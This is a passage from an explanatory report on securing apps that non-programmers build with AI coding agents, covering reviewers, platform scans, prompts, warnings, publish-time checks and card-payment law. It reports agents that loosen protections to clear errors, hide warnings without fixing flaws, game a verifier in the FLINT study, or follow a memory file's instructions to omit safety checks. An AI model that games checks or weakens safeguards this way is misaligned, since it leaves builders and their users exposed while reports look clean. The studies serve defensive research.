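| After two researchers judged each report | 1,186 | 5.9 |

About 56% of the merged reports were real (1,186 of 2,125). For a typical app, the merged list would give a builder 11 warnings, and about five would be false alarms or problems that nobody could exploit.

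The confirming agent removed most of those. It traced whether a visitor's input could reach the suspect line, looked for protections along the way and tried a harmless version of the attack on the live site. It discarded 838 reports. The two researchers then rejected 101 of the remaining 1,287, so 92% of the reports it kept were real. Any genuine flaws among the 838 would be missing from the final count.

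The 56% figure is for four reviews combined, so it isn't the accuracy of any one of them. The reviews also used a lot of computing, about 14 million tokens (the units of text that models process) and 39 minutes per app. The last stage required two people with security expertise, and the yoga teacher has no such help.

To estimate what the reviews missed, Deng and colleagues had two outside researchers examine 20 of the apps without seeing the AI's reports. The researchers found nothing that the AI had missed, which is consistent with a miss rate of up to about 15%, though they may have overlooked the same subtle flaws. The whole process also found 95.7% of the known flaws in Juice Shop, a deliberately insecure online shop used for security training.

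That score may not carry over to an unknown app. Juice Shop is famous and its flaws are public, so a model may recall them from its training data. Deng and colleagues note that some of the flaws became public after their models' training ended, which reduces this concern but doesn't remove it. In *Discovery or Memorization?*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how much recognition can help. They disguised real open-source apps by changing product names, addresses and other identifying details, and had agents look for a known flaw in each. On 20 of these flaws, the agents succeeded in 21% of attempts when the apps were disguised and 41% when the original names were restored.

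### Flaws in business rules

The full test contains 132 business logic flaws. One came from Graylog, a program for managing logs, which let ordinary users create access tokens for their own accounts. The code checked the permissions of the user making the request, then created a token for whichever account the request named, so a user could get a token for an administrator's account. The request and the reply looked exactly like legitimate ones.

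Claude Code with Opus 4.8 found 23% of the flaws, the most of any of the six agents. Together, the six found 63 of the 132 flaws in at least one attempt. Access to the source code raised the average from 11%, with only the running app, to 18%. More time and money helped little. In a follow-up with a larger budget, only 8 of 160 attempts on difficult flaws succeeded. The paper lists all 20 attempts with GPT-6 Astra as blocked, so it has no score for that model.

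A builder should expect a review of her own app to do better than these rates. The agents had to carry out the attack, usually within 20 minutes and for no more than $5, so identifying a suspicious line did not count. The flaws had also survived in established projects with many programmers. A gift code that works twice is easier to find than the Graylog flaw, but a reviewer still has to work out that the gift code should work only once.

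### Scans built into the platforms

Lovable automatically scans an app when the builder opens the publishing dialog. The scan takes 10 to 15 seconds, according to the company's June announcement (Lovable, 2026). According to its current documentation, the scan looks for database tables without row-level security, rules that give everyone access, packages with known flaws, and tools that the app offers to AI assistants without a login. This improves on the company's 2025 scan, which checked only whether a table had any rule. A rule that admits every logged-in member is harder to judge automatically, because it suits the class timetable but not the injury notes.

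The automatic scan doesn't look for flaws in the app's own code, but Lovable also offers a longer AI review that does. The review compares the server's code with the ownership rules in the database, which is the check that the download route needs, and it covers payments and paid features. Lovable's *Security view* says the review is free and usually takes 3 to 13 minutes. In most cases it runs only when someone starts it, although companies on the Enterprise plan can schedule it. An app with the most common kind of flaw in Deng and colleagues' audit could therefore pass the automatic scan, and its owner would have to know about the AI review to run it.

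If the automatic scan finds a critical problem, the builder can send it to the agent. The builder can also publish anyway, unless a workspace administrator has blocked publishing with critical problems. Lovable also connects to Aikido, a separately billed service whose agents attack the running app.

Replit's *Project Security Center* describes a similar arrangement, in which Replit checks the files its agent changes for common insecure patterns and exposed secrets, compares packages with lists of known flaws, and scans the app again before publishing. Paying customers can also get a full review, but they must start it themselves. According to Replit's *Agent security scans*, this review maps the app's routes, identifies likely threats, runs Semgrep and another scanner, and judges their findings in context. A higher level adds a live test. Replit tells customers that AI-generated code still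 needs a security review, especially the parts that handle logins, database queries and secrets.

Scans at publication can also catch files that shouldn't leave the builder's computer. On 31 March 2026, Anthropic published about 512,000 lines of Claude Code's source code because of a packaging mistake. Xie's VibeGuard, which inspects what a project is about to publish, detected every kind of planted problem in seven small test projects and passed an eighth, clean one. Xie built those projects for the test and treats the result as an upper limit on performance with real code.

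OpenAI and Anthropic sell reviewers aimed at software teams. OpenAI's *Codex Security now in research preview* describes an agent that explains how an app could be attacked, searches for flaws, tries to reproduce them in an isolated copy and proposes repairs. OpenAI says false alarms fell by more than 50% during early testing, but it doesn't give the starting rate, so it's unclear how many remain. The tool connects to GitHub, and OpenAI's *Codex Security* lists it for Pro, Business, Enterprise and Edu subscribers. Daniel Vaughan's *Codex Security CLI* (2026) reports that OpenAI released an open-source command-line version in July.

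Anthropic's *Claude Security* claims that the product catches business logic flaws and broken access control that pattern-matching scanners miss. The experiments with CodeQL and Semgrep support the claim about what scanners miss. The product also tries to disprove its own findings before showing them, a step that resembles the confirming agent in Deng and colleagues' audit. It began as Claude Code Security, a limited preview for Enterprise and Team customers, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Launches "Claude Code Security"*.

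No independent test of these four companies' current security products appears to be public. Yang, Kang and colleagues tested the ordinary Claude Code and Codex agents, not the security products. Lovable's *Secure vibe coding* acknowledges that the company's scan sometimes misses incorrect database rules, and gives this as a reason for adding an AI reviewer.

### Who judges a finding

When a scanner reports a finding, the yoga teacher must decide whether to repair it, ignore it or investigate. Lovable helps by explaining what could happen in plain language above the technical details. She can judge a warning that members can download each other's injury notes, because she knows the notes are private and can test this with two accounts, but she has no way to judge a warning about a missing request-forgery token.

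The developer knows more than the reviewer about some findings. A reviewer may correctly report that anyone can read the class timetable, but she wants it to be public. Replit lets her add such context before a review, OpenAI lets her edit the description of likely threats, and Anthropic invites customers to explain who can reach the app and which risks they have accepted. She can use these features to supply a rule that is missing from the code, such as "only the member and I may read an injury note."

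Developers are unlikely to judge a scanner's findings carefully when the list is long. Waseem, Ahmad and colleagues, in *Vibe Coding in Practice: Flow, Technical Debt, and Guidelines for Sustainable Use*, ran an AI-based security scanner over seven small apps of their own, none longer than 6,000 lines. It reported 970 issues, an average of 139 per app, and rated 801 high severity and none low. Deng and colleagues confirmed about six flaws per app in generally larger projects. The two sets of apps aren't comparable, but the gap suggests that many of the 970 were duplicates, trivial or wrong.

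Ignoring a finding takes a few clicks. In Lovable, the builder chooses a reason such as "This is intended" or "I accept this risk". On Replit, a critical problem blocks publication only until the builder repairs or dismisses it. Lovable also stores these decisions for its scanner and coding agent to use later. The company says this reduced ignored findings by about 20% in its own testing, but one mistaken dismissal could also suppress later warnings about the same flaw.

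### Telling the agent to fix everything

A developer facing a long list of findings can easily click Lovable's "Fix all" button, which sends every open critical finding and warning to the agent in one request. If the list is like the merged one in Deng and colleagues' audit, the agent will change about five things that didn't need repair.

Surikov (2026), in *Securing AI-Generated Code*, tested an automatic cycle of scanning and repair on 26 small Python tasks, with four Claude models and 80 full runs. A model wrote each program, an AI reviewer examined it, and the first model repaired the code. Afterwards, two static scanners had 42% fewer findings on average. When the repairing model also received the scanners' original findings, the reduction was 57%, and 65% to 75% of the programs, depending on the model, had no findings left.

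Depending on the model and the method, 15% to 22% of repairs also introduced at least one new kind of finding. If each repair has an 18% chance of doing so, independently of the others, six repairs have about a 70% chance of adding at least one (1 − 0.82⁶). A second scan would catch many of these, so it is worth running one after every round of repairs, as Replit's documentation advises. The documentation also warns that further problems can appear in larger projects once the most serious ones are fixed.

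Surikov's percentages are a generous measure of success. In the better-performing version, the model had seen which lines the scanners flagged, and the same scanners then judged the repaired code. The test covered nine kinds of flaw, but missing ownership checks were not among them. The experiment checked that each repaired program was valid Python but not that it still worked as intended.

Repairs can break an app, and asking the assistant again may not undo the damage. Waseem and colleagues built a code analysis tool whose results didn't display correctly. Each time they asked the assistant to fix this, it added hundreds of lines, including new error handling and debugging panels, but the fault remained. They eventually read the code and found a simple mismatch between the browser code and the server code. In another of their projects, the assistant changed one service's login method from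 signed tokens to session cookies, and the services that depended on it began rejecting requests.

A repair can also remove the warning without fixing the flaw. Given the warning "members can download other members' notes", the agent might only hide the download button on other people's profiles. Another scan of the server's code might catch this, unless the agent has also added a check that looks convincing, like the one on the reporting platform.

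Yang, Kang and colleagues studied this danger in FLINT, in which a language model names the checks that protect each route and a conventional program verifies them. They told a model to get flawed routes accepted by citing any real code that could pass for a protection. Its first attempt got three of 34 known flaws past the verifier. They closed each gap as they found it, but three of the last 27 attempts still exposed a new one. An agent that has to make a list of warnings disappear is under similar pressure, even though it isn't trying to deceive anyone.

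The teacher is more likely to notice either problem if she has the agent fix one finding at a time and keeps the previous version of the app. After the agent repairs the download route, she can repeat the two-account test on it. Dana's own download should work, and another member's attempt to download the same note should fail. If both work, the flaw remains, and if both fail, the repair has broken the feature.

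## Security instructions, warnings and refusals

Telling an agent to write secure code might prevent some flaws before the code reaches scanning and repair. The agent can also warn the builder about a risk, or refuse to continue until the risk is gone. Instructions are the easiest to try because they take a few words and no skill. Warnings work only if the builder understands them, and refusals interrupt a paying customer's work.

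### Replaying 70 flaws

Deng and colleagues tested instructions on 70 flaws from their audit of live apps. They chose flaws they could recreate, covering every category of cause except calls to nonexistent functions. For each one, they returned the project to its state before the flaw appeared and asked an agent for the same feature again. Then they checked by hand whether the same or a similar flaw had come back.

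The baseline used GPT-5.6 Terra, the middle of three models, and a short request of the kind a non-expert would write. Seven other set-ups each changed one thing. Each of the 70 tasks ran three times in each of the eight set-ups, for a total of 1,680 runs.

| Set-up | Runs in which the flaw returned | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 54 of 210 | 25.7% |
| "Ready for production" added | 23 of 210 | 11.0% |
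| Security skill installed | 25 of 210 | 11.9% |
| "Write well-structured code" added | 48 of 210 | 22.9% |
| "Review your changes" added | 50 of 210 | 23.8% |
| Stronger model (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 55 of 210 | 26.2% |
| Weaker model (GPT-5.6 Luna) | 83 of 210 | 39.5% |
| Detailed technical request | 96 of 210 | 45.7% |

Telling the agent that the code should be ready for production, which any builder could do, more than halved the rate at which flaws returned. It helped most with rules that nobody had stated, such as hashing passwords, where the flaw returned in 4 of 66 runs, down from 16. It helped less when the original agent had loosened a protection to fix an error, and those flaws returned in 7 of 27 runs, down from 13. The security skill did about as well overall, but it made no difference to tasks that an agent had put off and then forgotten.

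Asking for "production-ready" code doesn't guarantee secure code. Singh and colleagues included the phrase in all their prompts, but no tool limited failed logins when given the plainest one. Because every prompt included the phrase, their experiment can't show whether it helped. Its effect may also change with the next model, and Jha and colleagues recommend retesting security-critical tasks whenever the model behind an agent changes.

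The detailed technical request almost doubled the rate. After reading the logs, Deng and colleagues concluded that the agent had followed the technical instructions more literally and used its own judgement about security less. A builder who has a chatbot turn her plain description into a technical specification might have the same problem, unless the specification includes the security rules.

### Ten requests in a row

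An app takes many requests to build. Suppose the yoga teacher asks for ten features and each carries the baseline risk of 25.7%. The chance that at least one of them introduces a flaw is 1 − 0.743¹⁰, or about 95%. At 11.0%, the rate with "ready for production", it is 1 − 0.89¹⁰, or about 69%. To bring the chance of at least one flaw down to 10%, the rate per request would have to be about 1%.

These rates are too high for ordinary features, because every task in the experiment had gone wrong at least once before. But they also leave out some flaws, because the researchers looked for one particular flaw in each run, and a run that avoided it could still contain a different one.

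The calculation also assumes that the ten results are independent. If flaws tend to cluster in the same apps, fewer apps have any, but those apps have more of them. Results can also vary by chance. Deng and colleagues tested 560 combinations of flaw and set-up, and in 123 of them the three identical runs gave different results. The teacher could get a secure page today and an insecure one tomorrow from the same request.

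### Reviewing with and without a list

Asking the agent to review its changes prevented the flaw in only four more runs out of 210, which could be chance. Self-review worked better in Singh and colleagues' login experiment, but there it came with a checklist of official password guidance, and most of the improvement came from the checklist, before any review.

Without a list, an agent has little to compare its work with except the request, which doesn't contain the missing rule. The replay results fit this explanation. When nobody had stated the rule, the flaw returned in 16 of 66 runs both with and without the review. When the agent had taken a shortcut or loosened a protection, the review seems to have helped a little, with the flaw returning in 22 of 69 runs instead of 26. An agent can recognise these changes by looking at what it has just done.

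Agents find more flaws when asked a more specific question. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026), agents wrote missing pieces of large C and C++ programs. When asked to review the flawed pieces for bugs, the agents identified the flaw 69.9% of the time. These were memory-handling errors, which have a definite right answer, and the agents only had to name the flaw, not repair it. The figure therefore probably doesn't apply to deciding who may read an injury note.

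Zhao and colleagues tested two ways of making agents consider security before writing code. In one, the agent listed the kinds of flaw the task might lead to and then wrote the code with them in mind. In the other, the researchers told it the exact kind of flaw to avoid. Both lowered the share of features that worked, apparently because the agents focused on security at the expense of ordinary requirements and unusual cases. A builder will notice a broken feature and complain, which may lead the agent to remove the protection.

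### A paragraph of requirements

Andročec had Claude Code build six apps twice, once from a plain description and once from the same prompt with an added section of general security requirements, such as checking on every request whether this user may see this record. The plain versions had 51 confirmed flaws between them. The versions with security requirements had 24, none of them critical or high in severity. One plain version had a login token that anyone could forge, which its counterpart avoided. The version with security requirements did better for all six apps, but Andročec built each version only once and was the only person to judge the findings, so chance and judgement could account for part of the gap.

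*The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* repeats the comparison on a much larger scale. Claude Code and Codex each built 100 apps twice, with and without a fixed paragraph of security requirements, and scanners examined all 400. The paragraph cut the average from 20.1 findings per app to 13.5, and it worked about equally well with both agents. High-severity findings in the code the agents wrote themselves fell from 103 to 54.

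Most of the improvement was in problems scanners detect easily, such as missing cookie flags and error messages that reveal too much. The paragraph also included an instruction to let users act only on their own records, but scanners can't assess ownership checks, so the experiment doesn't show whether the agents followed it. The reduction seemed smaller in complex apps with several kinds of user than in simple ones, although the difference was uncertain.

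The security paragraph also led the agents to install about twice as many outside packages, and high-severity warnings about known flaws in packages rose from 198 to 344. Some of the added packages had no purpose. Among 38 pairs of apps without user accounts, 36 of the versions with the paragraph included a login or session package, compared with 17 of those without it. The agents apparently treated "hash passwords" as a feature to build. Twelve apps met the same requirements with simpler packages and had no high-severity package warnings, so a prompt that also names suitable packages might avoid most of the problem. The evidence for this is limited, because there were only twelve such apps and their packages were not assigned at random.

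In another part of their study, Sun and colleagues had agents build small web services from scratch. Adding one sentence that asked the agents to follow security best practices substantially improved the results of all three, which ran Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3. If a sentence with no technical information improves the code, the model already had some of the knowledge and wasn't using it. The makers of agents and app platforms could therefore add the sentence to every project, which would help builders, most of whom don't know to ask for this.

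Only the builder can add the rules specific to her business. In *A Quasi-Experimental Developer Study of Security Training in LLM-Assisted Web Application Development*, Kharma, Sabbah and colleagues (2026) trained 12 professional developers to state in their prompts what a feature does, which software versions it runs on, who may do what, and which security measures they expect. Each developer used GPT-5.2 to build one part of a user management system before the training and a different part after it.

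| Weaknesses found | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| All | 162 | 111 |
| Critical | 24 | 5 |

Authorization weaknesses fell by 53%, more than in any other area, while session problems hardly changed. All the developers did the untrained work first and there was no untrained comparison group, so practice may explain some of the improvement. The result still suggests that detail in a prompt isn't harmful in itself. The detail added in the replay experiment was technical, while here it included who may do what. The yoga teacher couldn't specify software versions, but she could write "a member can read only her own injury notes, and I can read everyone's."

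### When existing code and files pull the other way

The code already in a project also influences what an agent writes. Sun and colleagues placed finished web services beside the one the agent had to build. The agent didn't need them, and the prompt didn't mention them. The share of new services that were both working and secure fell by 3.4 percentage points on average when the finished services contained flaws, and rose by 4.4 points when the finished services were secure.

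The effect was much larger in the C and C++ programs, where the agent had to read the surrounding code to do the task. The researchers prepared two versions of each project that differed only in whether similar code elsewhere was secure. On average, the share of secure code from the agents was 35.4 percentage points lower in the insecure version. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote secure code 91% of the time in the secure version and 42% in the insecure one. When Sun and colleagues asked agents to explain their insecure choices, the agents cited other code with a similar flaw in 76.5% of their explanations.

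The yoga teacher might ask for an invoices page "that works like the injury notes page". If the notes page lacks its ownership check, the invoices page will probably lack one too. She would be safer having the notes page tested and repaired before asking for anything similar. For the same reason, the ten requests in the calculation above may not be independent.

Sun and colleagues tried to counter the effect by telling agents to be careful with existing code and not to bring in bugs from it. In the web services, this removed the harm for Claude Opus 5, reduced it for GLM 5.3 and did nothing for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also made the agents learn less from secure neighbouring code. Telling them to follow the style of the existing code made both effects stronger.

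Skills carry a different risk because they come from outside the project. *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents* (2026) reports that coding agents explicitly recognised a malicious skill file as a threat in only 1.99% of runs. The paper advises companies to review outside skills as carefully as unknown programs. A builder can't do that, so she should get any security skill from her platform or from a provider such as Stripe or Supabase, not from a stranger's page.

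### Warnings that nobody asked for

An agent that doesn't fix a risk could at least mention it. In *Do LLMs Consider Security?*, Sajadi, Le and colleagues (2025) measured how often chatbots warned about insecure code without being asked. They gave 300 questions that included insecure code, taken from the programming help site Stack Overflow, to Claude 3, GPT-4 and Llama 3. The chatbots pointed out the flaw in 12.6% to 40% of cases, depending on the model and the set of questions.

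In one question, a programmer's script fetched a list of web addresses but left stray characters at the end of each line. The script also had a setting that turned off the check that it had reached the genuine website. All three chatbots explained how to remove the stray characters, and none mentioned the setting. Builders also ask for help by describing the symptom they can see.

When the chatbots did give a warning, they explained the cause, the possible attack and the fix more fully than the human answers on Stack Overflow. These models are now very old, and they were reviewing a user's code rather than their own, so the percentages are weak evidence about a current agent.

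In the more recent replay experiment, Deng and colleagues read the logs of all 434 runs in which the flaw returned. In 90 of them (20.7%), the agent explicitly acknowledged the risk but wrote the insecure code anyway, often adding a comment, warning or recommendation instead of fixing the flaw.

If every one of those acknowledgements had led to a successful repair, the flaw would have returned in 344 of the 1,680 runs, or 20.5%, instead of 25.8%. Agents would be somewhat safer if they acted on what they already notice, but in most of the flawed runs the log showed no sign that the agent had noticed anything. Asking a specific question at the end, as Sun and colleagues did, might prompt more acknowledgements, but the agent would still have to act on its answer.

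### What a warning is worth

People who can program often fail to act on warnings. In *Exploring the Impact of Intervention Methods on Developers' Security Behavior*, Naiakshina, Yardim and Serafini (2025) gave 76 freelance developers a password storage task. Three of the four groups used an assistant resembling ChatGPT, rigged to suggest MD5, an old and very fast hash function that is unsafe for passwords. The researchers tried security prompts, warnings about the insecure suggestion, and official password guidelines.

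All three measures made the developers more aware of security. Even so, 32% of those who were told that the AI's recommendation was insecure accepted a weak method, believing it was secure, and many were confident about it. That figure alone doesn't show how much the warnings changed, since that depends on how many people accept the same advice without one. But a builder who cannot audit the code is in a worse position than these developers, who could have looked up MD5 and replaced it in a few minutes.

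For the yoga teacher, the value of a warning depends on where it appears and what it asks of her.

| Warning | What she can do with it |
|---|---|
| A comment in the code saying that the password check is still to be written | Nothing, because she never opens the file |
| A line in the agent's closing message saying that the export route has no authorization check | Ask for the check, if she reads that far and guesses that it matters |
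| A question: "Any member can download anyone's injury notes. Should I limit each note to its owner and you?" | Answer yes |
| A request for the signing secret from her Stripe account, without which the app will ignore payment notices | Find it and paste it in |

An example of the second kind comes from *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files* (2026), which studies the files of standing instructions that agents read at the start of a session. In one test, the file told Claude Code to leave out certain safety checks. The agent obeyed and wrote in its closing message, "As the project's CLAUDE.md asks, I added no extra null or bounds checks". It also warned that malformed input could still cause an error. A programmer would learn the weakness and its cause from this honest report, but the yoga teacher would understand only that the agent had finished.

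In most of these cases the agent could fix the problem more easily than explain it, and a warning leaves the decision to the builder, who can't write the missing check. Warnings make more sense when the agent needs something only she has, such as a key from her Stripe account or a decision on whether substitute instructors may read the notes. Even then, a plain question with a safe default would serve her better than a description of the flaw.

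Jha and colleagues point out that permission prompts depend on people understanding them, and that people can get used to approving them automatically. They recommend that makers of agents test whether users make informed decisions. Replacing ten technical warnings with ten plain questions might not help if the teacher presses "yes" to them all, so the agent should ask only about matters it can't settle itself.

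### When the request itself is insecure

Sometimes the builder asks for something that would create a security flaw. The teacher might write "members can't see their videos, just switch the access rules off", or "save everyone's card number so I can charge them for workshops". An agent can comply, comply with a warning, find a safe way to give her what she wants, or refuse.

The builder's purpose is legitimate in both cases, and each has a safe method. The agent can correct the rule so that only paying members see the videos. Stripe can store a card and charge it again later without the number passing through the app. The agent therefore seldom needs to refuse outright, and it is more useful to decline the unsafe method and offer the safe one. The builder loses nothing she cared about, provided the agent tells her about the change.

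Deng and colleagues' replay included four flaws that began with insecure instructions in the project, with 12 runs per set-up across the four. A flaw returned in one of the 12 runs at the baseline, none with the security skill, three with "ready for production", seven with the detailed technical request and eight with the weakest model. The numbers are too small to rank the set-ups. Deng and colleagues suggest that "ready for production" prompts an agent to supply rules that nobody mentioned but does not override an explicitly insecure request.

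Payment and database providers can also refuse requests, and their refusals don't depend on an agent's judgement. Stripe's rejection of raw card numbers and Supabase's newer default permissions are examples.

However, an error can lead an agent to weaken security. In the replay, flaws created when an agent cleared an error by loosening a protection recurred most often at the baseline (48%). For example, an agent that gets Supabase's permission error may grant everyone access. Stripe's refusal is harder to get around because nothing in the app can switch it off. A block should therefore test whether the app is safe as well as stop an unsafe step, because the agent will look for another way to make the step succeed.

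### The case for blocking publication

An app that nobody else can reach does little harm, so the natural time to block an unsafe app is when it is about to be published. Deng and colleagues argue that an unresolved risk should stop the agent from finishing, whereas today the agent often just mentions it in a comment. They want the makers of agents to turn the rules that nearly every app needs into a list that a program can check at each stage. Before an app goes live, the agent should also confirm, for example, that default passwords have been removed and secret files excluded.

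Their main reason is that the agent designs and writes most of the app, but its maker leaves security review and maintenance to a user who often can't do either. In an ordinary software company, a reviewer or a release check might catch a forgotten task. An app that a builder and an agent finish in a week has no such check unless the platform adds one.

Lovable and Replit scan apps before publication but usually let the builder override the result. A stricter platform could run a short list of named checks and refuse to publish the app until it passes. The platform would need to create two test accounts in the app and use Stripe's test mode, which is feasible because it already runs the app and its database.

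| Check before publication | How the platform could test it | When a failure might be harmless |
|---|---|---|
| No live secret key in the page | Search everything the browser downloads | Almost never |
| Forged payment notices do nothing | Send one without a valid signature | Almost never |
| Strangers can't read members' records | Request each table without logging in | A public directory or forum |
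| Members can't read each other's records | Request one test member's records as the other | Documents that members share on purpose |
| The login page limits guesses | Send a long run of wrong passwords | A separate service in front of the app does the limiting |
| A refund ends access | Refund a test payment and open a class | The owner lets people finish the month |

The first two could block publication with no exceptions. The last four depend partly on what the owner wants, so a failure should lead to a question in plain words, such as whether members are meant to see each other's records. Her answer gives the agent the rule that was missing from her original request.

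### Objections and replies

Protecting Dana isn't paternalism towards the yoga teacher, because the teacher's choice mostly affects Dana, who typed in her injuries without knowing how the app was built. Paternalism is a reasonable objection to blocking every app, since adults may take risks with their own projects, and many builders are making a habit tracker for themselves or a quiz for a class. A platform could instead apply the checks only when an app stores other people's data or takes money, which it can usually tell by looking for a login page or a Stripe key.

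False alarms are a more practical worry. If each of the six checks independently failed one sound app in a hundred, about 6% of sound apps would fail at least one (1 − 0.99⁶). A platform checking 100,000 sound apps a week would wrongly block nearly 5,900 of them, so the list has to be short and the tests exact. An AI reviewer's general findings would be a poor basis for blocking apps, since nearly half of the merged reports in Deng and colleagues' audit were not real flaws.

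A wrongly blocked builder may also be unable to get past the block. A programmer can read the failed test and see that it's mistaken, but the teacher can only ask the agent to try again, and each attempt may break something. The platform could let her open the app to a few invited people with test payments while a staff member looks at the problem. But staff cost money, and a platform with millions of free users would have a strong reason to offer an "ignore" button instead.

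Builders could also leave for a laxer tool. An agent such as Claude Code runs on the user's own computer, and the user can publish its work with any hosting company. A platform that blocks publication while its competitors don't may lose customers without making anyone safer. Nobody knows how many would leave. The loss would probably be small if the agent repaired most failures before the builder saw them, because the builder would notice only a slightly longer wait. In the 400-app experiment, the security paragraph raised Claude Code's median building time from three minutes to about six, and Codex's from just over two minutes to just under three.

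Builders would find security checks harder to avoid if the checks came from companies that nearly every app depends on. A builder can change platforms in an afternoon, but an app that takes payments still needs a payment provider. Stripe, for example, could send a forged notice to each new webhook address and hold back live payments until the app rejects it. Stripe couldn't check who may read the injury notes, because it never sees them. Only the platform or the company that runs the database could do that, and they compete with others for the same customers.

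The last objection is that a builder may treat a passed check as proof that her app is safe. Six checks would miss most of the kinds of flaw in the audit, and an agent that has to pass a known test may write code that does little more than pass it. A platform could reduce false confidence by stating what it tested ("we tried to read one member's records as another") and never showing a general badge such as "secure". It could also vary its test requests so that an agent can't prepare for each one.

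## Legal duties for card payments and personal data

Most platforms let a builder publish an app despite a failed security scan, so legal duties often matter only after something has gone wrong. Suppose two things happen to the yoga teacher in the same week. A member finds that he can read everyone's injury notes, and a thief uses her leaked Stripe key to send a $3,000 payout to his own bank account. She has members in Europe and the United States. In outline, the duties fall like this:

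| | Leaked injury notes | Stolen payout |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher | Must protect the notes, report the leak and possibly pay compensation | Bears the loss under her contract with Stripe |
| The app platform | Must secure the systems it runs and tell her about breaches there | Usually nothing, under its terms |
| The agent's maker | Usually nothing, unless its systems handle members' data | Usually nothing, under its terms |
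| Stripe | Nothing, because it never receives the notes | Must secure its own systems and may try to stop the payout |

Nearly all of these legal duties fall on the developer, who cannot audit the code. Several of the entries are debatable, though, and European law on defective software changes on 9 December 2026.

### The card industry's standard

The PCI Security Standards Council (PCI SSC), founded by Visa, Mastercard and other card companies, writes PCI DSS, the security standard for businesses that accept cards. It published version 4.0.1, *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard*, in June 2024. The standard applies mainly through contracts. Card networks impose it on banks and payment providers, which pass it on to shops, and the teacher accepts it when she opens a Stripe account. Nevada has also written it into state law. The standard protects only card data, so an app could leak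 every injury note and still comply.

Small businesses assess themselves with a questionnaire, and which one they use depends on where card numbers go. The shortest is SAQ A. According to PCI SSC's *Important Updates Announced for Merchants Validating to Self-Assessment Questionnaire A* (2025), it is for online, mail and telephone sellers that don't store, process or transmit card data electronically on their own systems. They must also confirm that their payment provider complies with PCI DSS for the services they use. To meet that condition, they previously had to review the provider's formal attestation, according to the change history in a form completed by the software company CoolLife (2025).

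| How the app takes cards | Questionnaire | Condition about scripts |
|---|---|---|
| It sends the customer to the provider's page | SAQ A | None |
| It shows the provider's form in a frame on its own page | SAQ A | The seller must confirm that scripts can't attack the site |
| Card numbers pass through its own server | SAQ D, the longest | The full requirements on payment page scripts |

The script condition concerns attacks in which someone plants code on a shop's page to copy card numbers or cover the real form with a fake one. PCI SSC had planned to require small online shops to control every script on their payment pages and detect tampering. In January 2025, after industry complaints, it dropped both requirements from SAQ A and added the condition instead. Davis Wright Tremaine's *PCI SSC Clarifies Obligations for Ecommerce Merchants That Outsource Payment Card Processing* (2025), a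 law firm's note, explains that merchants couldn't tell how to confirm they met the condition for work they had outsourced.

PCI SSC's official answer to this question is that the condition applies only to embedded forms. A seller with an embedded form can either protect the page on its own or get its provider to confirm that the form includes the protection when installed as instructed. With hosted checkout, the yoga teacher doesn't have to meet the condition. *SAQ A eligibility*, a guide from the payment provider Adyen, notes that the dropped requirements still apply to some other merchants.

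Among other things, SAQ A still covers security updates, default passwords and a scan of the website every three months by an approved company. The developer also has to declare that her systems never handle card numbers, which she can't confirm from the code. She can make a test purchase and check that the address bar shows Stripe's address before she types a card number. An agent that later adds a "save your card" box to the app's own pages would make her declaration false without her noticing.

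Once card numbers reach the app, the developer faces more than 200 requirements under the card industry's security standard, PCI DSS, including rules on how to develop software. She may never keep the three-digit security code after the bank approves a payment, even in encrypted form. Public regulators seldom get involved when a shop breaks the standard. Instead, the card networks charge the shop's bank or payment provider, which can pass on that charge and the bill for a forensic investigation under its contract with the shop.

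### Who reviews code that an agent wrote

Apps that handle card numbers are subject to PCI DSS, the card industry's security standard. Under requirement 6.2.3.1, as reproduced on the site WithPCI, if a business reviews its custom code by hand before release, the reviewer must know secure coding and must not be the code's author. A manager who is neither the author nor the reviewer must also review and approve the change.

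This works in a company with three people. For the yoga teacher, it depends on who counts as the author:

- If the agent is the author, she is a different person and could review the code, but she doesn't know secure coding.
- If she is the author because she gave the instructions, somebody else has to review the code.
- If a second AI agent does the review, no person with the required knowledge has reviewed anything.

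Under any interpretation, she would have to hire someone to do a manual review. She could then approve the release as the manager, although her approval would add little to the reviewer's judgement.

However, the rule applies only if the business chooses manual review. The standard also accepts automated review, and a static scanner or an AI reviewer could qualify as the tool. This is a weak point in the standard for agent-written code, because static scanners are poor at spotting missing ownership checks. An app could pass an automated review and still let members read each other's notes.

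According to PCI SSC's *AI Principles*, an AI system shouldn't give management approval because it can't accept responsibility. AI may write, test and deploy software, but businesses shouldn't automate the whole chain without human oversight, and one named person should be accountable for what the AI does. PCI SSC also warns that a system trained to write software may not have been trained to write *secure* software. Under PCI SSC's *Integrating Artificial Intelligence in PCI Assessments* (2025), the assessors who check larger businesses may likewise use AI for tasks such as reading documents, but AI can't be the assessor.

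These principles are guidance, except for the first, which is that using AI removes none of the standard's requirements. They don't specify how much the human has to understand. For software updates, PCI SSC accepts anything from a blanket approval to a separate approval for each system, depending on a risk analysis. When a builder who cannot audit the code clicks "publish", a human is involved in the release, but she cannot analyse its risk.

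In PCI SSC's interview series *The AI Exchange*, the security testing company atsec says its employees must review all AI-generated code in detail before anyone uses it. The firm regards running unknown AI code as no safer than running code copied from an untrusted website. Similar concerns predate AI agents. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Software Security Galaxy* (Sondhi and Marcinko, 2024), a conference talk about tools for building software with little or no code, listed insecure authentication, wrong settings and a lack of visibility among the problems with these tools.

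The principles also advise keeping access tokens and other high-impact secrets away from AI systems. The platform is consistent with this advice if it stores the teacher's Stripe key so that the agent can use it without reading it, but she can't tell whether it does from the box where she pastes the key.

### Approving a payment in Europe

European banks must check that the person paying online is the cardholder, using at least two of three things: something the customer knows (a password), has (a phone) or is (a fingerprint). This rule, called strong customer authentication, comes from the EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2) and has exceptions, such as for some small payments.

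The duty falls on banks and payment providers, so the teacher breaks no law if her code handles the step badly, but the bank will decline the payment and she will lose the sale. Under PSD2, a seller or provider that doesn't support the step must compensate the customer's bank for any fraud that results. Stripe's hosted page carries out the step without any work by the agent. For renewals, Dana approves the first payment, and the rules usually let later ones through without her approval because the teacher's side starts them. Her bank can still ask her to approve one, and the app has to tell her when it does, or her membership will lapse without her knowing why.

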